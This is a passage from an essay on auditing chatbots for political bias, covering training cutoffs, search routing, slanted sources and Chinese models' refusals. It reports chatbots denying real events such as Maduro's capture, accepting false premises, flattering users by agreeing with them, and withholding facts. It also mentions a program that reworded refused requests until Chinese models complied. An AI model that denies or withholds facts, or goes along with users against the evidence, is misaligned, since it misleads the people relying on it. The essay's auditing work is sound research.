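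With changes in both directions, adding and subtracting error rates separates the two effects, as it did for opposite versions of a proposition. Let E(R) be the error rate on offices that Republicans took from Democrats, and E(D) the rate on offices that Democrats took from Republicans:

effect of recency = [E(R) + E(D)] / 2

lean against Republicans = [E(R) − E(D)] / 2

If the model gets 70% of party changes wrong in one direction and 50% in the other, that would mean a recency effect of 60 points and a lean of 10. Successions within one party should then produce errors about 60% of the time. If they produce far fewer, changes of party control are probably harder for the model in some other way, perhaps because they are more surprising. The changes in each direction also have to be about equally famous, and a change of president is better known than a change of governor in Virginia.

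The US Congress will soon provide a larger reversed case. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search will probably answer that Republicans still control both, so its errors will run against Democrats. If models make this error about as often as earlier models with equally old knowledge missed the Republican takeover of the Senate in January 2025, outdated knowledge is enough to explain both. If they make it much less often, a political lean becomes more likely, but the president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, so a model might guess that result. Results from much older models will be misleading, because Democrats also controlled the Senate in September 2024. A model with that cutoff would be right about the Senate in 2027 despite its outdated knowledge.

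### Scoring ignorance and denial separately

A training cutoff can explain why a model has no information about an event, but it doesn't justify an answer that the event never happened. Whether a lack of reports in the training data is evidence against an event depends on when the event would have happened. If someone had shot a presidential candidate a year before the cutoff, the data would contain thousands of reports, so their absence is strong evidence against the shooting. If the shooting would have come after the cutoff, the data would contain no reports whether or not it happened, so their absence isn't evidence. It is still reasonable for the model to rate such a shooting as unlikely, since they are rare, but the accurate answer is that its training data can't show whether one happened.

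Models often deny things they have no information about, even when politics isn't involved. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the documents the models could search. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game". When models had no documents to search, letting them reason before answering significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in eight of 13 models, and answers shifted towards denial. This finding changed when the study counted denials as admissions of ignorance.

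A confident denial of a Republican victory is weak evidence of bias by itself. It is stronger evidence if the model responds to questions about equally recent Democratic victories with an admission of ignorance. To make this comparison, an auditor needs to score at least four kinds of wrong or missing answer separately. After Trump's inauguration, "Biden is president" would be an outdated answer, "Harris is president" would be an invented one, "Trump did not take office" would be a denial, and "I have no information after September 2024" would be an admission of ignorance. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes outdated answers from invented ones, relative to each model's cutoff.

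The invented figures below are for two chatbots that each answered 100 questions about recent events favouring each party.

| Chatbot | Events favouring | Correct | Admits ignorance | Denies the event | Denials as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | Republicans | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Out of date | Democrats | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Leaning | Republicans | 20 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
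| Leaning | Democrats | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

An auditor who counted anything but a correct answer as an error would find a 40-point gap for the chatbot that is only out of date and no gap for the politically biased one. The last column supports the opposite conclusion, but only if the events are equally recent and equally surprising.

The number of denials also depends on the instructions. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" when they lacked the information, which probably produces fewer denials than ordinary users see. They also warn that their grading model might give a high score to an answer saying that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, although he died that March. Thakur and colleagues' grading model agreed with the majority of human graders on 96% of 70 answers. Most of the disagreements involved answers that admitted ignorance and then made a denial,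 which Thakur and colleagues always count as denials. Meta AI's reply about Biden needs a separate rule because it gave both the outdated answer and the correct one, which a model with no information about the inauguration could not have done.

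## How can failures of web search be separated from bias in the answer?

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Claude and Gemini found the news, but ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that no credible reporting supported the story and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation.

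*Wired* attributed the denials to training cutoffs, and that version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argues that the cutoff can't be the whole reason. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference probably came from search routing, the system's decision about whether to search.

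The two explanations are compatible, since a routing failure explains why ChatGPT relied on its training data instead of searching the web, and an old cutoff explains why that data was out of date. The evidence is thin because there is only one answer from each date, and OpenAI could have changed the routing after *Wired*'s article. But a shortage of early reports probably doesn't explain the first answer, because Claude and Gemini found some.

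Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. Neither explanation involves political party, and it isn't obvious which party the news helped, since some Americans saw a success for Trump and others saw an illegal attack. Still, a fraud flag could have a partisan effect if it caught startling news that suits one side more often than startling news that suits the other. Outsiders can't easily check this because AI companies don't disclose how their systems route questions.

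Routing can create a large gap between parties even if the model itself treats them alike. If s is the share of questions for which a system searches, then

error rate = s × (error rate after searching) + (1 − s) × (error rate without searching)

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of recent events wrong when it searches the web and 80% wrong when it doesn't, whichever party the events favour. If it searches for 90% of events that favour Democrats but only 60% of those that favour Republicans, it will get 12.5% of the first group wrong and 35% of the second. Making it search every time would reduce both rates to 5%, which would show that the gap came from how often it searched, not from how it handled the evidence. But the decision to search could still be biased. If the events were equally recent and the questions worded alike, an auditor would need to explain why the system searched less often for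 events that favour Republicans.

### How much depends on finding the right page

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how heavily chatbots rely on search. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they had a language model write five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News reports. They put the resulting 2,100 questions, in six languages, to six chatbots with search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was 16–17 points lower on average.

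They then switched search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell by between 31 points (GPT-5) and 46 points (Grok 4), to 51–61%. Guessing would score 20%. Grok 4 went from about one error in each day's 25 questions to 12. Failing to search for news about one party would therefore produce a far larger gap in accuracy between parties than a slight political lean in the model would.

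With search on, the six chatbots made 1,497 errors. Three language models sorted them by cause, and a majority vote usually decided.

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: the search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Badly formatted answer | 9.2% |
| Override: the model preferred its own reasoning or beliefs to the evidence | 8.2% |
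| Fact attached to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misreading of the correct source | 3.3% |
| Confused or outdated timing | 1.8% |
| Missing qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

When sources disagree, an answer taken from one of them can easily be mistaken for an invention. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots that found those sources repeated their figures. All six chatbots were least accurate on the Hindi questions, averaging 79% against 89–91% for the other services. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor retrieval, since the models handled Hindi well. One group of users can apparently get much worse answers even when the model isn't biased against them, and the same could happen with one party's news if the search tools covered its usual outlets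 badly.

Political bias in the strict sense is most likely to appear in overrides, where the model retrieves relevant evidence but bases its answer on something else. Neither an old training cutoff nor a failed search can explain such an error. An example would be a chatbot that retrieved three sound reports of the Butler shooting and still denied that it happened.

However, Suzgun and colleagues did not test for political bias or record which party each fact favoured, and many of their questions had nothing to do with parties. Some overrides were ordinary mistakes, such as converting an article's 2,500 miles into 4,096 km and then choosing the wrong option. The number of relevant overrides is also small. If overrides were as common among errors on the US and Canada questions as elsewhere, the six chatbots together would have made only about 15 on those questions. The sorting of errors was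 also imprecise. The three judging models all disagreed on 141 errors, more than the 123 overrides in the whole study, and a fixed rule settled those cases.

How often a model rejects good evidence when it receives some, calculated separately for facts that favour each party, is a better measure for an auditor than the share of its errors that are such overrides. That share also depends on how many other errors the model makes. Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8–9.7% for the other chatbots, but Gemini 3 Pro made few errors, so this comes to roughly 28 overrides in 2,100 questions. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors, so it would have made between 18 and 31 overrides.

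A false premise in a question can also misdirect the search. In another test, Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered real news to create questions with false premises. One question credited the conservative Heritage Foundation with an estimate of how much of Project 2025 the White House had carried out, but the estimate came from the Center for Progressive Reform. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of 100 such questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. The researchers suggest that the models treated the user's version of events as true and searched for information to match. Mirrored questions therefore need equally accurate premises, or an auditor may mistake the effect of a false premise for a partisan difference.

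### Testing one step at a time

Four tests can locate the fault more precisely. Each keeps one more part of the system the same for both parties.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a partisan gap in this test would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Force the search | Makes the system search for every question | Unequal routing is not the only cause |
| Log the search | Records the search terms and every document returned | If one party's documents are worse, retrieval is at least partly responsible |
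| Fix the documents | Turns search off and supplies equally good documents about both parties | The model treats the evidence differently |
| Swap the source | Credits the same document to outlets on opposite sides | Distrust of particular outlets can't fully explain the difference |

The log has to include the search terms, because bias can enter through them. The model usually writes these terms itself, and a search for "Maduro capture hoax" will return different pages from a search for "Maduro captured". Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate faults in the search engine from faults in how the model used it.

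The links in a chatbot's answer are a poor substitute for a log of the pages the model read. They may omit some of those pages, and they don't prove that the model relied on the pages it cited. In the BBC study, chatbots that cited sources more often weren't reliably more accurate. Links from the Gemini models led through redirects that the researchers couldn't trace automatically.

Even with a complete log of the model's searches, an auditor still needs to test the model on fixed documents. Suppose the auditor compares only questions for which the search returned good reports. If the search engine finds good reports of Republican news only when the story is major, the Republican questions left in the comparison will be easier than the Democratic ones. Supplying the documents avoids this, because the auditor decides what the model reads about each event.

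These tests usually require an API, the interface through which programmers use a model, and the model may behave differently there than in the public chatbot. An auditor should first measure errors in the chatbot, where routing and filters work as they do for users, and then use the API to find where those errors begin.

### What models do with documents they are given

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared how well models fact-check from memory, with web search and with supplied documents. They asked 15 models to rate 6,137 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the ratings with macro F1, where 1 is a perfect score.

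GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory and 0.90 when given summaries of six PolitiFact articles that appeared relevant. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 0.76 without the summaries and 0.92 with them. Across all the models, the summaries raised scores by 233% on average.

The test was easier than it sounds because a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying its label. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims. We can therefore learn little from the scores about how models weigh raw evidence, but they suggest that most models rarely override an authoritative verdict.

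Even with the answer supplied, GPT-4o often mislabelled "Pants on Fire" claims. With search and summaries, it correctly labelled only 64% of them, compared with 93–98% of the claims in each of the other five categories, most likely because it gave many of them the milder rating "False". If PolitiFact gives its harshest rating to one party's politicians more often, the model would make more errors about that party even if it treated both parties the same way. The study doesn't compare errors by party, though PolitiFact's records of who made each claim would allow it.

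DeVerna and colleagues also found that turning on search doesn't guarantee a model will use it well. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27 with search and 0.32 without, and it cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. An auditor who forces a search has to confirm that documents reached the model.

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to separate search failures from bias, because it controlled what the models read. It asked three models where seven German and eight Dutch parties stood on policy questions. The models read documents from official voting guides, rewritten to a similar length and style. Language models then graded each answer for accuracy to the document, neutral wording and honesty about uncertainty.

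When the document clearly stated the party's position, the models averaged 97% on the German questions, and scores for individual parties ranged from 94% to 99%. Mixing the right passage with irrelevant ones, or replacing it with the position of the most distant opposing party, changed the average by no more than a point. The models therefore mostly reported what the document said, even when it was false. Scores fell to 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when another passage contradicted it.

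Differences between parties also grew when the evidence was poor. With no relevant passage, Qwen3.6 Flash scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. The scoring suggests that this gap, which looks like bias against Die Linke, mostly reflects how readily Qwen relied on memory, not how often it got the party's positions wrong. Qwen often acknowledged that the evidence was missing and then answered from memory anyway, most often for Die Linke, and the graders penalised this even when the answer was right. Across all parties, 79% of Qwen's answers from memory matched the party's real position.

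To test whether the party's name mattered, Peters and colleagues replaced it with a label such as "Party A". With clear documents, this mostly made little difference, except to how much the models toned down a party's rhetoric. With vague documents, most parties' scores improved slightly, but those of BSW, a newer party, fell for two of the three models. So the name seems to affect how a model interprets unclear evidence, though not always to the party's disadvantage.

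These results suggest looking for political bias where evidence is incomplete or contradictory, as it is in the first hours after an attack. But they come from a single run of each question, and no human checked the grading. Reporting a party's stated position is also easier than deciding whether a disputed event happened. When given conflicting passages about German parties, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often went with the first one, so an auditor should present every set of documents in several orders.

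Neither study varied which news outlet a document came from. An auditor could credit the same report to a left-leaning outlet in half the prompts and a right-leaning one in the other half, and include facts that favour each party. The rejection rates below are invented.

| Report credited to | Rejects facts favouring Republicans | Rejects facts favouring Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlet | 9% | 11% |
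| Right-leaning outlet | 21% | 7% |

An auditor who used only the left-leaning outlet would find that the model rejects slightly more of the facts that favour Democrats, while one who used only the right-leaning outlet would find that it rejects facts favouring Republicans more often, by 14 percentage points. Some of this difference between outlets is reasonable, because outlets have more reason to exaggerate news that helps their own side, so a report that embarrasses their own side is more credible. Averaging over the two outlets cancels that effect if it is equally strong for both. The model then rejects 15% of facts favouring Republicans and 9% of those favouring Democrats, a 6-point gap that the outlets' names don't explain.

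### Changing what the web contains

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, varied the evidence available online without controlling the search. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article, and asked again afterwards. By then, the web had at least one more page with the correct answer.

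Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before it published its fact checks and six after. For example, three models treated a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real, but all three answered correctly once the fact check was online. When an error disappears like this, its most likely cause was a lack of good sources. However, other outlets may have corrected the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it left unchecked.

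The errors that remained are more interesting for an audit of bias. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, although another Gemini model and Grok had used Full Fact's article to correct themselves. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the two models failed to find the article or found it and ignored it. Grok dropped a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor. He took office in 2026, so Grok may have made the new error because its knowledge ended in late 2024, as measured for Grok 4.

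Full Fact's method could be used to compare parties, though Full Fact did not do so. An auditor could collect false claims that hurt each party and record how often fact checks of similar prominence correct them. If a chatbot retrieved both sets of fact checks equally often but kept repeating the falsehoods about one party, routing and retrieval could not explain the difference.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used APIs instead of their consumer products. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI said the prompts had contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. These are fair reasons to doubt that ordinary users saw the same errors. Google's other argument, that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website, is weaker. Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so the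 retest couldn't show what Gemini would have answered before they were published.

### When the sources are slanted

A neutral model can give a one-sided answer by faithfully summarising one-sided pages. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

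Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, or about 61 answers against 20. The gap could reflect a preference for left-leaning sites or just the number of articles available, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a system that picked relevant articles at random would produce roughly this ratio. An auditor should therefore divide each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it published. The combined rate of 48.2% is probably higher than users would see on ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard chose questions involving these sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells source ratings for chatbot answers.

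An answer drawn from a partisan site can favour one candidate even if every statement in it is accurate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises an NPR test in which ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 responses, about half of the total. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. These citations don't show that the answers were false. Forum AI counts factual errors, partisan leans and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets together as flaws, which makes these problems harder to tell apart.

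Slanted sources can favour either side. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election guide controlled by a right-wing activist, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude relied on established non-profit voter guides at first, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Because a chatbot's sources can change in this way, an auditor has to question it about both parties at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that, late in the campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas.

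Chatbots sometimes cite propaganda because the web offers little else on a topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found little evidence that Russian propagandists had successfully manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. It attributed chatbots' occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to these gaps, or data voids. Ordinary search results are a useful baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. If a chatbot cited one party's sites far more often than search engines did, the difference would need a further explanation.

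In the PolitiFact study, the pages that OpenAI's search models cited were mostly reliable but tended to lean left, even after DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact itself. They did not establish whether the models, the search tools or the supply of reliable pages caused this. They also based a site's leaning on which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter, so an accurate site could be rated left-leaning because its audience was mostly Democratic.

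### Does source selection count as the system's bias?

Under the definition that holds sources equal, repeating a slanted page doesn't make a model biased if it would have repeated a page slanted the other way just as readily. But the answer also depends on the search provider, the ranking and any list of trusted sites, all of which the company chooses. A user who gets a one-sided answer can't see whether the model or the search setup was responsible.

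If every imbalance in the sources counted as bias, AI companies would be held responsible for what other people publish and for the effects of copyright disputes. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did. The researchers suggest that compliance with the BBC's restrictions on automated copying may explain much of the difference.

Auditors should apply the same counterfactual test to the selection of sources. Selection is biased when the system would have been less likely to choose the same page if it had favoured the other party, with relevance, reliability and the number of competing pages held equal. The system can be biased in this way even if the language model treats every page it receives fairly. Auditors should report this bias separately from the model's own, because fixing it means changing the search rather than the model.

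To measure this, an auditor could write 20 articles about an invented election, ten favourable to each candidate and matched for length, detail and apparent reliability, and let the system search only those. Repeating the test with the candidates' parties swapped would show whether the system favours one party's articles or a particular style of writing.

For now, the evidence points to careless selection more than partisan selection, at least for ChatGPT. ChatGPT cited fake local news sites that boost Democrats. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026, for NPR) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so a lack of better pages doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's use of them. But in the Post's tests, ChatGPT also cited the right-wing Ballot Brief in more than a fifth of its election answers. Favouring any page that resembles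 a direct answer to the question would plausibly lead to both results, while a preference for Democratic sources would be unlikely to lead to the second. The two tests used different questions, so they can't rule out a smaller preference for one side.

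## How can one tell whether the model knows the fact it denies or withholds?

A chatbot that denies the Butler shooting happened may have no information about it. But if the same chatbot, with web search off, can name the town where a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024, something besides missing information must have contributed to the denial, such as the wording of the question, a refusal rule, chance or a political lean.

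Passing any of these tests suggests that the model has the information, but a model that fails them all may still have it, because one refusal rule can block every test. A pass counts only if the test didn't supply the fact. If a reworded question triggers a web search and the original doesn't, the auditor has found a routing failure. Search should therefore be off for both questions, and each should be asked in a new conversation so that the first exchange can't reveal the answer to the second.

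### Four ways to ask for the same fact

| Probe | Example for the Butler shooting | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | "What happened at Trump's rally in Butler on 13 July 2024?" | The question hints that something happened |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with "a shooting", "a power cut", "a stage collapse" and "nothing unusual" as options | The model may guess |
| Another language | The original question in Spanish | Training data and filters differ between languages |
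| Classification | "Sort these ten events into real and invented" | The model may sort by how plausible each event sounds |

Every probe needs some invented events as a control. If a model also reports a shooting at an invented rally, its report of the Butler shooting isn't evidence that it knows about the real event.

Guessing is easy to correct for across many questions. If a model picks the right answer with probability P from m options, and guesses evenly when it doesn't know, the share of facts it knows is

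k = (P − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right knows about 60% of the facts, if it guesses evenly among the options on the rest. To test whether it knows about a single shooting, one can ask for the town, the date, the venue and the gunman's name. A model guessing evenly among four options for each would get all four right only once in 256 attempts, on average. Repeating one question doesn't help, because a model may make the same guess every time.

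The auditor can then compare how often the model denies facts that it knows. Suppose it denies 30 of 100 facts that favour Republicans and 10 of 100 that favour Democrats. If it knows 75 of the Republican facts and 95 of the Democratic ones, and denies everything it doesn't know, ignorance accounts for 25 of the Republican denials and five of the Democratic ones. The model then denies five known facts on each side, which is 7% of the Republican facts it knows and 5% of the Democratic ones. But if it knows 95 facts on each side, it denies 26% of the known Republican facts and only 5% of the Democratic ones. The second result would be much stronger evidence of political bias, although the events described by the two sets of facts would still need to match in other ways, such as how violent they were.

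### Knowledge and rejection in the German study

The German study of political misinformation, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, measured what models knew before testing how they handled falsehoods. It took the parties' positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting guide, for the 2024 European election. For each position, it asked GPT-4o and two smaller models three times whether a party held it and three times whether the party did not. Six correct answers counted as strong knowledge, four or five as moderate, two or three as weak, and one or none as a false belief.

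The models then answered loaded questions, which take a false claim for granted. One question was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which the party opposes. The question about each falsehood had six versions with different verbs, and the models answered each version three times. Human annotators gave a reply two points if it rejected the falsehood, one if it was imprecise and none if it went along with it, so the three replies to each version could score from 0 to 6 in total.

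GPT answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the falsehood in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded questions. A tendency to agree seems to explain part of this gap. On direct questions, GPT was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. The smaller models' rejections didn't vary consistently with what they knew, so the study compared parties only for GPT.

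GPT rejected 60.5% of the falsehoods about the far-right AfD, 39.9% of those about Die Linke, and roughly 26% of those about the CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD. The averages below, calculated from the study's published distributions, break these results down by what GPT knew.

| GPT's knowledge of the position | Die Linke | SPD | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
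| Moderate | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Strong | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Differences in knowledge account for more than half of the gap between GPT's average score for the AfD and its average for each other party. GPT had strong knowledge for 69% of the questions about the AfD, compared with 49% for Die Linke, 31% for the SPD and about a quarter for the CDU/CSU. Its average score across all questions was 4.1 for the AfD, 3.0 for Die Linke and 2.3 for both the SPD and the CDU/CSU. If GPT had known the other parties' positions as well as the AfD's, and had behaved the same way at each level of knowledge, the averages would have been 3.6 for Die Linke, 3.5 for the SPD and 3.4 for the CDU/CSU.

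In the top row, where GPT's knowledge was weak, it mostly went along with falsehoods about the other parties but often rejected those about the AfD. The study describes this effect as independent of knowledge, and it is the study's best evidence for a political lean. But the percentages imply that the AfD figure in that row is based on 24 loaded questions about four positions. GPT rejected the falsehood all three times for six of those questions, and all six could be about the same position.

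Two features of the scoring also make "weak knowledge" hard to interpret. A model that answers yes to every direct question gets three out of six, which counts as weak knowledge however much it knows. Since GPT tended to agree, it may have known some of these positions well. The annotators counted replies that admitted ignorance as rejections. If GPT was more likely to say it lacked information about the AfD than about other parties, the AfD's score would rise even though GPT had given the right response.

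The study suggests an explanation other than bias against the AfD. People argue more about the AfD and Die Linke than about centrist parties, and GPT may have learned from human conversation to challenge claims about controversial subjects. Both parties score slightly higher than the two centrist ones in the bottom row, which fits this explanation. But in the top row, GPT rejected falsehoods about Die Linke no more readily than those about the SPD, which does not fit. The AfD is also further from the centre than Die Linke, and the study says it is unclear whether a far-left outsider party would have got the same treatment.

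All the claims in this test were false, so even if GPT did treat the AfD differently, it was more accurate about the AfD as a result. The study also collected replies to loaded questions with true premises, which could show whether GPT rejects true claims about the AfD too, but didn't analyse them.

### What Chinese models withhold

Chinese models provide the clearest cases of withholding. The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning mentioned 72 sensitive topics that its answers left out. Pan and Xu compared Chinese and American models. As controls, they asked less sensitive questions about China and repeated the test in English. Even with these controls, missing knowledge could still explain part of the gap between the models.

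In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed what 14 models wrote when asked to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. They included only people with a Wikipedia article in all six languages, to keep to figures of current, worldwide relevance. They left out the smallest models, which often fail to recognise a name. Of 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals.

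DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused to answer questions about people born in China more often than questions about others. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and refused very often when asked in Russian. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the Russian models' refusals, because a Russian company's model should know more about Russian politicians than about most foreign ones, and Russian is its main language.

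Noels and colleagues divided refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. The first two probably come from a filter outside the model, so they are almost no evidence of what the model knows. A composed refusal may be an honest admission of ignorance. Mistral, a French model, gave one when the prompt misspelled the surname of Mussolini's mistress, Clara Petacci. The researchers acknowledge that some refusals were honest admissions like this, and they had no separate test of whether a model could identify the person. For example, when asked about Liu Xiaobo, DeepSeek replied only that it could not answer and that its makers had created it to be "helpful and harmless", so we can't tell from the reply whether it had any information about him.

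Counting refusals can also miss withheld facts. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures, but it often omitted details that at least 80% of the models' descriptions included. This measure is imprecise for China, because only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures had any detail about alleged crimes that met the 80% threshold.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used tighter controls. It tested four Chinese models on 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of the fictional ones. Kimi, one of the models, gave a detailed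 plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities. The models could clearly do the task, so inability can't explain the difference.

This comparison within each model is much more convincing than the study's comparison between countries. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for non-political harmful ones. But randomly reassigning the models to the two countries produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time, and the estimate fell to about −1 when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. The American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China but almost none of the others.

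The design comes closer to measuring political lean than the earlier Chinese studies did, because half the requests supported the government and half opposed it. The Chinese models refused anti-government requests 15 percentage points more often than pro-government ones. They refused requests that involved organising other people 27 points more often than those that didn't, and they refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government. Both figures average over all three settings, which include foreign and fictional governments, so the 15-point difference doesn't directly measure a preference for the Chinese government.

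The researchers then gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify how much potential for collective action each one had. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed every classification, and correctly labelled political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused 62 of 432 classifications, all for requests to organise political activity in China. In the main experiment, however, the four models had refused 42% of the anti-government requests that involved no organising. The models evidently could tell criticism from organising, but often refused both.

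This is good evidence against one kind of ignorance, but the 42% comes from English prompts, while the probe was in Chinese. The models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who uses a second language as a probe therefore has to count deflections as well as outright refusals.

The probe also tests whether the model can recognise that a request criticises the government, which it can do without knowing anything about the event behind the criticism. A test of factual knowledge has to use a classification that depends on information missing from the prompt. For example, an auditor could list several pairs of Chinese cities and dates and ask the model whether each pair corresponds to an earthquake, a protest or a sporting event.

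Rewording a refused request can also reveal what a model is able to do. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had a program rephrase refused requests up to 64 times each, and the Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of those they had refused in English, which shows that they could write the material. But a model asked a factual question that many times might invent answers, and one of 64 could be right by luck. An auditor should therefore choose a few neutral wordings in advance and report the results of all of them.

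### The America.gov chatbot

Sometimes a deployed chatbot changes its answers so quickly that the change can be used to test what it knows. The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the federal government, on 29 September 2026. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

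On launch day, reporters asked America.gov, Trump's new AI website, about the 2020 election, and it replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that it began declining "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It declined to discuss the election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions.

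The next day, Lotz got a refusal at about 9:15 a.m., according to *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026). An editor in New Jersey also got a refusal, but the bot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon.

Ignorance can't explain these refusals, because the system had given the answer hours earlier. Retraining is also implausible, since someone would have had to retrain the models during a speech and largely undo the effect by the following afternoon. An operator can, however, change a chatbot's instructions or filter within minutes. Because the chatbot worked from government web pages, its first answers show only that the system had access to the facts. Gemini and Grok may not have learned them in training.

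None of this shows who made a change, or proves that anyone did. The design studio, the GSA, Google and xAI all had a part in the system. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is close to what a model treats as "too political", chance could determine whether the model answers it. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. These explanations fit the mixed results of 30 September well, but are less convincing for launch day, when refusals spread across several subjects soon after the chatbot had been answering freely. New instructions seem the most likely cause of that change, though a few reporters' attempts are weak evidence.

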